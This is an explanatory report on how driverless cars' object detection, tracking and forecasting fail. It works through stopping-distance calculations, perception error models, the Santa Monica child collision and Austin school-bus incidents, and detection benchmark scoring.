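# Object-Detection and Forecasting Failures in Driverless Road Vehicles

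## How a driverless car detects, forecasts and acts

A driverless car is a road vehicle that drives itself, with nobody on board who has to watch the road or take over. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which passengers hail by app in a growing number of cities in the United States, China and elsewhere. The hardware and software that drive the car are called its automated driving system (ADS). The ADS has to detect objects around the car, which means using sensor data to decide whether an object is present, where it is and what kind of object it is. It also has to forecast where other road users will go in the next few seconds, a task that company filings usually call prediction. Mistakes in either task can cause a collision or a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a needless hard stop in traffic, and no person on board can correct them.

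### Automation levels and operating limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and catch whatever the system misses. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. Level 4 removes that duty. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), defines a Level 4 system as one that handles every aspect of driving within restricted areas or conditions, manages its own failures and makes a safe stop by itself. Driverless operation is Level 4 driving with nobody on board in the driver's role. Companies also test Level 4 systems with a safety driver at the wheel,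 so not all Level 4 mileage is driverless.

These restrictions make up the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS has approval to drive. The domain can grow or shrink over time. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from driving its cars on the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market where it sold them but continued its service on city streets.

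When a Level 4 car cannot safely continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. A stop on the shoulder or in a live traffic lane can meet that definition, so the remaining risk depends a good deal on where the car stops.

When an ADS has low confidence in its reading of a scene, it may first request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a distant person. The ADS continues to drive, whereas in remote driving the distant person steers and brakes. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash. The ADS had used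 the agent's wrong answer as an input, so the error had the same effect as a misreading by the software.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman on the kerb is about to cross the road 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph (about 11 metres per second). The car is a little under four seconds away. These figures are illustrative.

Most robotaxis carry three kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and texture but do not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, so a pedestrian appears as a small cluster of points in three dimensions, with fewer points at greater distances. Radar does the same with radio waves, at coarser resolution, and also measures speed along the line of sight. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using lidar for geometry, cameras for signs and the colours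 of traffic lights, and radar for velocity and for conditions where rain, fog or dust obscures the cameras. Waymo also uses a detailed stored map. Radar's speed measurement is less useful for a pedestrian crossing at right angles to the beam, because the pedestrian has almost no speed along it.

The sensors send these readings to the detector, a neural network that outputs a list of objects. Each entry has a class (pedestrian, cyclist, car), a three-dimensional box with a position and a heading, and a confidence score. The system discards entries with scores below a threshold that engineers set. Raising the threshold removes more entries for objects that do not exist, but it also discards some real people.

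Tracking links the lists of detections over time, so that the woman keeps one identity and the car can estimate her position and velocity. In each cycle, the tracker predicts the position of every known object, matches new detections to those predictions and corrects its estimates. It has to work over several cycles because single measurements are noisy. If each position has a typical error of 10 centimetres and detections arrive a tenth of a second apart, a speed computed from just two of them will typically be off by about 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. Averaging over more cycles removes most of that noise, but the tracker then takes longer to register that a standing person has started walking.

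The forecaster receives the tracks, the map, the state of the traffic lights and the positions of other road users. Because the woman's next move is uncertain, it outputs several possible paths with probabilities: 70% that she waits, 25% that she crosses straight over and 5% that she walks along the kerb. These probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that outcomes forecast at 25% happen about 25% of the time.

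The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. One common approach gives each candidate plan a penalty under each forecast and weights the penalties by probability. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000, slowing early has a penalty of 20, and holding speed would hit the pedestrian if she crosses. At a 25% chance of crossing, holding speed has an expected penalty of 250, more than the 20 for slowing, so the car slows. At 1% the expected penalty is 10, and the car holds its speed. The threshold is 2%, the ratio of the two penalties. Real planners also apply firm limits, and they repeat the calculation many times a second. A poor forecast can therefore improve once the pedestrian steps off the kerb, but by then the car has less road in which to stop.

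The planner outputs a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. A controller turns it into steering angle and brake pressure.

### The errors possible at each step

| Error | Step | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection (false negative) | Detection | The object list has no entry for the woman |
| Phantom object (false positive) | Detection | The list has a pedestrian where there is only a reflection, and the car brakes for nothing |
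| Wrong class | Detection | The list has her as a signpost |
| Wrong position or speed | Detection or tracking | Her box sits a metre too far from the road, or her speed reads zero while she walks |
| Lost track | Tracking | She passes behind a van and reappears as a new object with no history |
| Wrong path | Forecasting | None of the forecast paths leads across the road |
| Right path, too little probability | Forecasting | Crossing is among the paths, but at 1% |
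| Wrong path, too much confidence | Forecasting | "Waits at the kerb" stands at 99% |

The last two rows overlap because probabilities add up to one, but they can lead to different driving. If the forecaster gives crossing a 1% probability and spreads the rest over many paths, some close to the car's lane, those nearby paths are still a reason for the planner to slow the car. That reason disappears if nearly all the probability is on "waits at the kerb".

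Errors in one stage can also cause errors in later stages. If the detector classifies the woman as a signpost, the forecaster will process that input correctly and predict that she will stay put. Repairing the fault therefore requires finding the earliest wrong output, not the last one before the crash. Occlusion, in which one object hides another from the sensors, is a special case because there may be no reading of the woman to interpret while a van hides her completely. A cautious planner can still slow the car near places where a person could be hidden.

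In a planning error, the object list has a person's position and speed right, the forecast gives her actual path a fair probability, and the planner still brakes too late or swerves the wrong way. If the system records each step, the company can usually tell from its logs which kind of error occurred, but readers of public accounts often cannot. The California construction-zone incidents are equally consistent with a car that failed to detect cones and barriers and one that detected them all but misjudged which lane was open. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco leaned towards the second explanation, saying that automated vehicles can identify everything on the roadway but often fail to understand the context. His comment was an expert's general impression, not a finding about those cars.

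### Systems trained end to end

In the chain above, each step passes an explicit result to the next. Some developers instead train one neural network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of such "end-to-end" systems. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, presented EMMA, a Waymo research model of this type. EMMA is a large model based on Google's Gemini that takes in camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and a text record of the car's recent motion, and outputs the car's future waypoints.

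That design does not require a list of objects or a set of forecast paths. The network may well encode the pedestrian somewhere in its internal values, but no engineer has assigned any of those values to her. If the car fails to brake, the log may contain only the input sensor data and the output trajectory. The log would be the same whether the network did not encode her at all, represented her as someone who would wait, or had learned a bad response to people who cross.

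Investigators can check indirectly, either by training a second, small network to identify objects from the driving network's internal values, or by replaying the scene with the pedestrian moved or erased to see whether the trajectory changes. A known weakness of the first method is that the driving network may contain information about the pedestrian that does not affect the steering.

Waymo's production system sits between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and "embeddings", learned strings of numbers with no fixed human meaning. A second component, a vision-language model trained using Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both components feed a decoder that forecasts the behaviour of other road users and generates paths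 for the car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists these forecasts and paths as separate outputs, "agent predictions" and "driving actions". Engineers can train the parts jointly, as in an end-to-end system, and still inspect the objects. But because the decoder also receives embeddings, a correct object list does not prove that the information behind the car's chosen path was correct.

A separate onboard validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as independent, but the 2025 post lists signals for trajectory validation among the decoder's outputs, so the layer appears to rely at least partly on the model it checks.

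Tesla relies on eight cameras without lidar, so its software must estimate distance from their images. Axios describes the system as camera-only and end-to-end, but it is unclear from that description whether the software also produces object lists for display or internal checks. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses lidar as Waymo does, but in a different kind of vehicle. The Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) describes a purpose-built, pill-shaped car that can travel in either direction and has no steering wheel or accelerator pedal.

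Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo has more driverless experience than its US rivals, so its judgment is worth taking seriously. But Axios points out that this judgment also suits Waymo commercially, and neither of the company's two posts gives test results that would let an outsider check it.

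### Where driverless services run at the end of 2026

Waymo is the largest US operator. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that it operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. WFTV, relaying CNN, gives 13 operating areas, but the two outlets may group neighbouring cities differently. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The fleet size is less certain because the figure of about 4,000 vehicles in UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000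 robotaxis by end of 2027* comes from unnamed sources.

Other US services are much smaller. Zoox serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas and has carried more than 1 million riders. In August 2026 it announced its first paid rides, in Las Vegas, days after the federal road-safety regulator allowed commercial use of its cars, which have no human controls (Reuters, *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week*, 2026). Tesla runs cars with no supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. Its San Francisco Bay Area service is not driverless, because every car still has a safety driver.

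Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million "autonomous" kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a report for the technology site DoNews. Comparisons with Waymo's figures require caution, because the 30 cities include places such as London where Apollo Go is only testing, and the "autonomous" kilometres may include driving with a safety driver in the car. Pony AI, another Chinese operator, reported having 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September in its *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It sells driverless rides in Chinese cities including Shenzhen, and in September it began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb, Croatia.

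## Calculations and simulations: how an error becomes a collision

Many detection and forecasting errors do no harm, because the car corrects them while it still has room to brake. Whether an error leads to a collision depends on the car's speed, the distance to the object and how long the error lasts. Simple physics gives a first estimate, and simulations can then follow a car through thousands of errors or replay a real crash with a different driver in place of the ADS.

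### Stopping distance and late detection

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when an object comes into view ahead. During the response time t, the ADS detects the object, decides to brake and builds up brake pressure, while the car covers v·t metres. The car then slows at a steady rate a. Coming to a stop takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a metres. The stopping distance is therefore:

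d = v·t + v²/2a

A car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) that takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard at 7 m/s² covers about 9 metres before the brakes act and 23 metres afterwards, or 32 metres in total. These are illustrative values for a dry road. If rain cuts the braking rate to 4 m/s², the total rises to 49 metres.

If a stationary object is 32 metres ahead and the detector reports it one second late, the car travels 18 metres during that second and another 9 during its normal response, which leaves 5 metres for braking. Braking with deceleration a over a distance s lowers the speed from v to √(v² − 2as), so the car hits the object at about 35 mph.

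If an object is exactly one stopping distance away, even a short delay causes a collision. A delay of Δt seconds gives an impact speed of √(2a·v·Δt). In this example, a tenth of a second leads to an 11 mph impact and half a second to a 25 mph impact. With a delay of about 1.3 seconds, the car hits the object without having braked. At 25 mph the stopping distance is only 14.5 metres, so a car that detects an object at the same distance one second late still stops 6 metres short of it.

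A late forecast reduces the distance left for braking in the same way. If the woman on the kerb is 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph, the car can lose about 2.3 seconds and still stop short of her. But suppose the forecaster gives her a 1% probability of crossing, the planner holds the car's speed, and she steps into its path when it is 10 metres away. The car then hits her at about 18 mph, even if the detector has reported her in every frame. Only a better forecast, or a planner that slowed near her as a precaution, would have left enough distance to stop.

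Phantom objects create the opposite danger. Suppose a robotaxi traveling at 40 mph mistakes a reflection for an obstacle and brakes hard, and the human driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. If both vehicles brake at 7 m/s², the following vehicle hits the robotaxi at a closing speed of about 23 mph.

### Why persistent misses matter more than the average

A detector with a 90% detection rate misses an object in 10% of frames. At ten frames a second, it must miss the object ten times in a row to delay detection by one second. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

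Successive frames are not independent, however, because they show nearly the same scene. A detector that misses a woman in a dark coat against a dark van will probably miss her again a tenth of a second later. If the chance of a first miss is 0.1 and the chance of another after any miss is 0.9, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%.

The average miss rate is 10% in both cases, but a run of misses lasts 1.1 frames on average when frames are independent and ten frames, or one second, when misses persist. Halving the miss rate to 5% with persistence still at 0.9 halves the risk, to about 2%. Reducing persistence to 0.5 with the miss rate still at 10% lowers the risk to 0.02%. Benchmark miss rates are averages over many frames, so they alone cannot be used to determine how misses cluster in time.

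The tracker can fill a gap of a few frames for an object it is already following, but not for one the detector has never detected, so consecutive misses are most dangerous when a person first comes into view.

### Perception error models

Testing a planner in simulation can require artificial camera images and lidar returns for the real detector to process. Producing them takes a lot of computing, and unrealistic images may cause errors that the detector would not make on the road. A perception error model simulates the detector's mistakes instead of its sensors. It takes the simulator's exact list of objects in the artificial world, deletes some, shifts others and passes the altered list to the planner. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write this as PEM(W) = W + ε, where W is the true state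 of the world and ε is the error.

Engineers can estimate ε by running a detector on recorded drives in which people have labelled the real objects and counting its mistakes. The error rates have to vary with distance, object type and occlusion, and also depend on what happened in the previous frame. A model that draws every miss independently can match a detector's average miss rate exactly and still produce almost no one-second gaps in detection, which makes the planner look safer than it is. A common remedy is a Markov chain, in which the chance of missing an object depends on whether the detector missed it in the previous frame. The calculation with a persistence of 0.9 is a simple example.

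Error models cannot reproduce a kind of mistake that is absent from the recordings they are based on, but they are useful for searching for dangerous mistakes. Researchers using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, have constructed errors that make a planner fail even though the detections score well on standard metrics.

### Following a car that keeps disappearing

Yan and colleagues used an error model to study adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps a set gap behind the vehicle ahead. Their model switches randomly between normal perception and a miss, and adds noise to the measurements in both states. During a miss, the controller still receives a noisy estimate of relative speed but no usable measurement of the gap.

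In the low-miss case, misses begin at a rate of 0.5 per second and end at a rate of 4 per second. The average miss therefore lasts a quarter of a second, and the system misses the lead car 0.5/(0.5 + 4), or about 11%, of the time. In the high-miss case, misses begin at a rate of 3 per second and last just as long on average, so the system misses the lead car about 43% of the time.

The researchers designed a controller that accounts for these error statistics. In normal operation, it responds to both the gap and the relative speed, but during a miss it ignores the gap. They combine the gap and speed errors into one positive quantity and prove that, under certain conditions, its expected value falls whenever the errors are large. Errors can grow during a miss as long as the controller reduces them enough between misses.

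Yan and colleagues compared this controller with a standard car-following formula, a rule-based controller and a learning-based one. Each drove 500 simulated runs per scenario, starting 10 metres behind the lead car with a target gap of 5 metres. With the low miss rate, all four kept control, although the formula and the rule-based controller performed much worse once the lead car's speed varied. With the high miss rate and the same varying speed, only the new controller remained stable. The other three failed, with collisions about 4 and 7 seconds into the runs.

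The varying-speed scenarios differ only in how often misses begin, so this assumed rate accounts for the failures. The rate did not come from a real detector, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that real rates may change with weather, traffic and light. Under the stated rates, only about 2% of misses last a second or more, so the simulations are a weak test of the long gaps that are most dangerous in the stopping-distance example.

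The new controller also depends on the ADS detecting a miss while it is happening. The ADS can realistically do this for a lead car it was tracking a moment ago, but not for a pedestrian the detector has never reported, because nothing in the object list would then indicate a gap. The mathematical guarantee bounds only the average squared error, which does not rule out a collision in a particular run.

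### Accident risk over a year of driving

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a much longer period of 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving. Its car moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 m/s (about 34 mph), and braking or not braking. Braking at 2 m/s² or more represents a hazard on the road. The model does not simulate individual frames or objects. The researchers used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these states.

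When a hazard arises, the simulated car either detects it in time or overlooks it for a short period. The average delay ranges from 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections to 2.9 seconds in slow driving at intersections. An accident ends the run and is classed as serious if the car was in a fast state and minor if it was in a slow one.

Popov and colleagues could not get the ADS's failure rates from recordings of ordinary driving, so they tried a range of assumed values. In one set of runs, the car overlooks one hazard in 1,000 but always responds correctly to hazards it detects in time. Over 9,100 hours, the probability of a serious accident is 0.1%, and that of a minor one is 0.12%. In another set, the car detects every hazard, but its driving policy, meaning the planner and any safety monitors, fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵. The probabilities are then 1.2% for a serious accident and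 about 2% for a minor one. When the researchers combined both kinds of failure, they found that settings other than the driving policy's failure rate made almost no difference.

That finding depends heavily on how the simulation treats missed hazards. In both the runs with only missed hazards and the runs with combined failures, the simulation rules out any accident until the car detects the hazard. In the stopping-distance example, by contrast, a 0.8-second delay at 40 mph leads to a 32 mph impact.

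The model also appears to assume a very low risk of an accident after a late detection. In the recordings, drivers who went from fast cruising to fast braking between intersections had cruised for about 21 seconds on average. Even if hazards arose just ten times an hour, a car that overlooked one in 1,000 would overlook about 91 over 9,100 hours. Yet in the model, that car has only a 0.2% chance of an accident over that time, or roughly one accident for every 40,000 overlooked hazards. This rate may be reasonable for mild braking in traffic, where a late response often does no harm, but probably not for a child running into the road.

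In a further set of runs, accidents could happen before the car detected a hazard, and the car missed only one hazard in 10,000. With a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the total probability of an accident was 4.8%, compared with just over 3% under perfect detection. With a rate of 10⁻⁶, it was 1.6%, compared with well below 1%. Several settings changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from accidents before detection. The results still weaken the case for treating detection as secondary.

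The probability of overlooking a hazard is also given per hazard, while the driving policy's failure rate is given over time. The assumed values of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ therefore do not mean that one component is a hundred times more reliable than the other. Popov and colleagues call their detection assumptions "very optimistic" and list the probability of overlooking a hazard among the settings that significantly affect safety.

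The model is more useful for comparing locations under the same assumptions than for estimating the absolute probability of an accident. For a given probability of overlooking a hazard, serious accidents were more likely between intersections, while minor accidents were more likely at them. A developer could use this to decide where better detection would help most.

### The Santa Monica collision and the model driver

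In a counterfactual simulation, analysts reconstruct a real crash from recordings, replace the ADS with a model of another driver and calculate what would have happened. The result depends on the model driver's response time and braking, and on which parts of the original scene the analysts leave unchanged.

Waymo used this method after one of its driverless cars struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, the car had dropped off a passenger outside the school at about 8:30 a.m. and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit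 her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reported that fire department responders examined her at the scene and released her.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a "fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post does not name the model or show the calculation. The NTSB account confirms the initial speed but does not give the speed at contact.

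If both drivers start at 17 mph and brake at 7 m/s², the stopping formula gives 3.6 metres to slow to 6 mph and 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so Waymo's claimed advantage is equivalent to braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person. This difference is plausible and valuable for a pedestrian, but it concerns only what happened after the girl came into view.

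A careful driver might have been going more slowly before that point. It was drop-off time, cars were queuing by the school, and an SUV blocked part of the view, all of which suggested that a child could appear. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened its investigation on January 28. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says investigators will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby, and whether it kept to posted speed limits.

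The wording "in this same situation" suggests that Waymo's model driver also approached at 17 mph. If so, the comparison cannot show whether the car's approach speed was a mistake, because the modeled human and the car approach at the same speed.

The table below varies that speed, assuming braking at 7 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 seconds for the ADS. Under these assumptions, Waymo's figures imply that the girl appeared about 7.4 metres ahead and that the attentive driver's response time was 0.8 seconds. These calculations are rough and do not reconstruct the crash.

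| Speed when the girl appears | Contact speed with the ADS's response | Contact speed with the attentive driver's response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | 19 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An attentive person would have done better at 13 mph than the Waymo car did at 17 mph, but far worse at 25 mph. The ADS would have avoided the collision at 15 mph, whatever response time and braking rate are assumed, as long as both are the same as at 17 mph. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes more road than stopping from 15 mph, so the car would have had room to stop.

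The difference between 15 and 17 mph matters because of where the crash happened. The NTSB placed it in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was therefore within the limit at that spot, but the preliminary account does not give its speed inside the 15 mph zone.

The table treats the girl as a stationary obstacle, but she was moving quickly from the car's left to its right. Since the car's right corner hit her, she had almost crossed in front of it, and if the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her. Slowing down earlier would have shortened the stopping distance and given her more time to cross. A full counterfactual would need to include her path as well as the car's and try several approach speeds rather than one.

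If most human drivers travel at close to 25 mph on that street during drop-off, Waymo's comparison may understate its advantage over typical drivers. Even so, 17 mph may still have been too fast for that place and time.

Both federal investigations appear to remain open. In September 2026 the NTSB's page still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report from November, described NHTSA's Santa Monica case as separate from a new inquiry into school buses. *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (Albeu, 2026), published on an Albanian news site the same month, described the case as continuing.

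NHTSA has also asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and children, and requested any simulations of the incident, along with video showing the car's planned path and its forecasts for other road users. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

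## Detection benchmarks: which objects are missed

Yan et al. and Popov et al. had to assume how often their simulated cars missed an object. Benchmarks measure this on real recordings. A benchmark consists of recorded drives, boxes people have drawn around the objects in them, and fixed rules for comparing a detector's output with those boxes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong et al., 2025) traces the development of benchmarks from KITTI, released in 2012, to nuScenes, which has 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore. The Waymo Open Dataset, with 1,150 scenes, is the other main test for cars with lidar.

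### How a detector is scored

The scoring software first pairs detections with labelled objects. Under the nuScenes rules, the centres of the two boxes must be close together, measured along the ground. *RLG-TPV* (2026) gives the distance limits as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, with the final score averaged over all four. Waymo's rules instead use overlap, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026) gives the minimum overlap as 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

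If a detector gets the size and heading of a 4.5-metre car right but places it 0.9 metres too far away, the overlap between the predicted and actual boxes is 3.6/5.4, or 0.67. Waymo's rules therefore count the car as missed and the predicted box as a false detection, while nuScenes accepts the box at three of its four distance limits.

A correct pair is a true positive (TP), a detection with no partner is a false positive (FP), and a labelled object with no partner is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

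precision = TP / (TP + FP)

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision and detection rate both depend on the confidence threshold, whereas average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. The software lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against detection rate and takes the area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes of object. Phantoms also lower AP, so an AP of 80 does not mean that a detector finds 80% of objects.

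nuScenes has a second headline figure, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of it is mAP and the other half reflects errors in the matched boxes' position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked.

### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 cars and 100 pedestrians, and neither reports objects that aren't there. Detector A misses only 20 cars, all parked at the kerb about 45 metres ahead. Detector B misses only 20 pedestrians, all in the driverless car's path about 15 metres ahead.

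Each detector finds 180 of the 200 objects and makes no false detections, so both have a detection rate of 90% and a precision of 100%. All the misses are in one class. Precision in that class stays at 100% up to a detection rate of 80%, where the precision-recall curve ends, so its AP is 80. The other class has an AP of 100. Both detectors therefore have an mAP of 90, and if their boxes are equally accurate, they also have the same NDS.

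Under the earlier assumptions, a car travelling at 25 mph needs 14.5 metres to stop. The pedestrians that Detector B misses are almost at the last point where the car could still stop. Breakdowns by class and distance would show that the detector has trouble with pedestrians and that the ones it misses are close, which the headline score does not show.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

*Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) breaks down the nuScenes results of a lidar detector with an mAP of 68.1:

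| Class | AP |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 90.2 |
| Car | 88.5 |
| Traffic cone | 81.4 |
| Bus | 78.8 |
| Motorcycle | 75.2 |
| Barrier | 72.5 |
| Bicycle | 61.1 |
| Truck | 59.5 |
| Trailer | 43.2 |
| Construction vehicle | 30.6 |

The high pedestrian score is partly due to the matching rule. At the loosest limit, a box almost 4 metres from a person still counts as a match. Under Waymo's rule, an error of about 27 centimetres is enough to reject a pedestrian box 80 centimetres wide, and pedestrian scores are lower. Pedestrian scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

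Detectors without lidar score lower on nuScenes. *RLG-TPV* lists CRT-Fusion, which uses cameras and radar, at 50.0 mAP. In the same comparison, the released software for CRN, another camera-radar detector, reached only 47.25, below its published mAP of 49.0, so small differences between detectors may not be meaningful.

In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim the best result so far on the Waymo Open Dataset. The team, mostly from Waymo, trained models of up to 500 million parameters on 50 million examples from the company's driving logs. More data and larger models kept reducing the error, but by less each time.

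Average precision does not tell a reader how many objects a detector misses at a particular setting. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, fixed the confidence threshold at 0.1 and published detection rates for three systems on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, another public dataset:

| System | Sensors | Cars, nuScenes | Trucks, nuScenes | Cars, Argoverse 2 | Trucks, Argoverse 2 |
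|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii with AB3DMOT | Lidar | 70% | 57% | 54% | 44% |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 67% | 55% | 60% | 47% |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and cameras | 60% | 43% | 56% | 30% |

The detector missed four to seven trucks in ten, but many of these were far away or posed no threat. It also detected some of the trucks counted as missed but misjudged their position, because Kaul and colleagues counted a truck as missed if the centres of its predicted and labelled boxes were more than 2 metres apart.

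### Distance and occlusion

Lidar beams spread out as they travel, so the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A pedestrian who returns 50 points at 10 metres returns about two at 50 metres.

Waymo's difficulty levels can be used to measure this effect. Level 1 covers objects with more than five lidar points that annotators did not mark as hard, and Level 2 adds objects with as few as one point. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, adding those objects lowers CenterPoint's AP from 76.4 to 68.7 for vehicles and from 79.2 to 71.9 for pedestrians. The Level 2 score still includes all the Level 1 objects, so performance on the added objects alone must be considerably worse. Waymo's rules also allow results to be split by distance, though many comparison tables omit this. *MonoCLUE* (2025) gives the distance bands as under 30 metres, 30 to 50 metres and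 beyond 50 metres.

Both benchmarks also cover only objects within a fixed range. *FALO* (2025) gives this range as 50 metres for nuScenes, and Waymo results commonly extend to 75 metres. Under the earlier assumptions, a car travelling at 65 mph needs about 75 metres to stop, so nuScenes scores are not evidence that a detector would find a stopped vehicle on a freeway in time.

Occlusion also removes sensor readings. KITTI sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard by their size, how occluded they are and whether the image edge cuts them off (*WinMamba*, 2025). In *PAVE* (2025), a dataset from production vehicles, a camera detector did worse on motorcycles and bicycles than on cars, trucks and people, mainly because the two-wheelers were often distant or partly hidden.

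Adding a second viewpoint is one way to measure how much occlusion impairs detection. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a German intersection with sensors on both a car and the roadside. Using only the car's lidar and camera, the detector had an mAP of 34.9 on objects visible to a roadside camera and 61.9 on objects visible to the car's camera. The matching rules also differed, so hidden objects do not account for the whole gap. Adding the roadside sensors raised the mAP on objects visible to the car's camera from 61.9 to 71.1.

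The detector that combined the car's sensors with roadside sensors tended to place objects slightly too far away, which could make a planner brake late. Liao and colleagues rescored the detectors with a measure that penalises boxes placed farther from the car than the real object. For the lidar-only version, adding the roadside sensors raised the ordinary score from 57.0 to 67.5, but raised the new score only from 55.1 to 55.8.

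nuScenes does not score detectors on fully hidden people, because its team discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points. If the Santa Monica crash were a nuScenes scene, the girl would have no box while the SUV hid her completely, and a detector would not be penalized for missing her.

### Rain, fog and darkness

Researchers usually test detectors in bad weather by adding simulated weather to clean recordings, so the results are only as realistic as the simulation. Dong and colleagues did this in 2023 for nuScenes-C, part of a set of benchmarks with 27 kinds of sensor corruption, and tested detectors trained only on clean data. In simulated snow, the mean average precision (mAP) of BEVFormer, a camera detector, fell from about 42 to 6, while that of CenterPoint, which uses lidar, fell from 59 to 56. In simulated fog, CenterPoint fell further, to 44, and BEVFormer fell less,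 to 33.

The 2022 paper BEVFusion splits results on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings, by time of day. CenterPoint, a lidar detector, had an mAP of about 63 by day and 35 at night. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness itself is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The night scenes also contain a different mix of streets and objects.

More recent detectors are designed to rely less on whichever sensor is failing. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a detector with separate camera, lidar and combined branches, which is trained on the original nuScenes data and then tested on degraded data without retraining. This is a fair test of adaptation because the detector cannot learn the appearance of fog during training.

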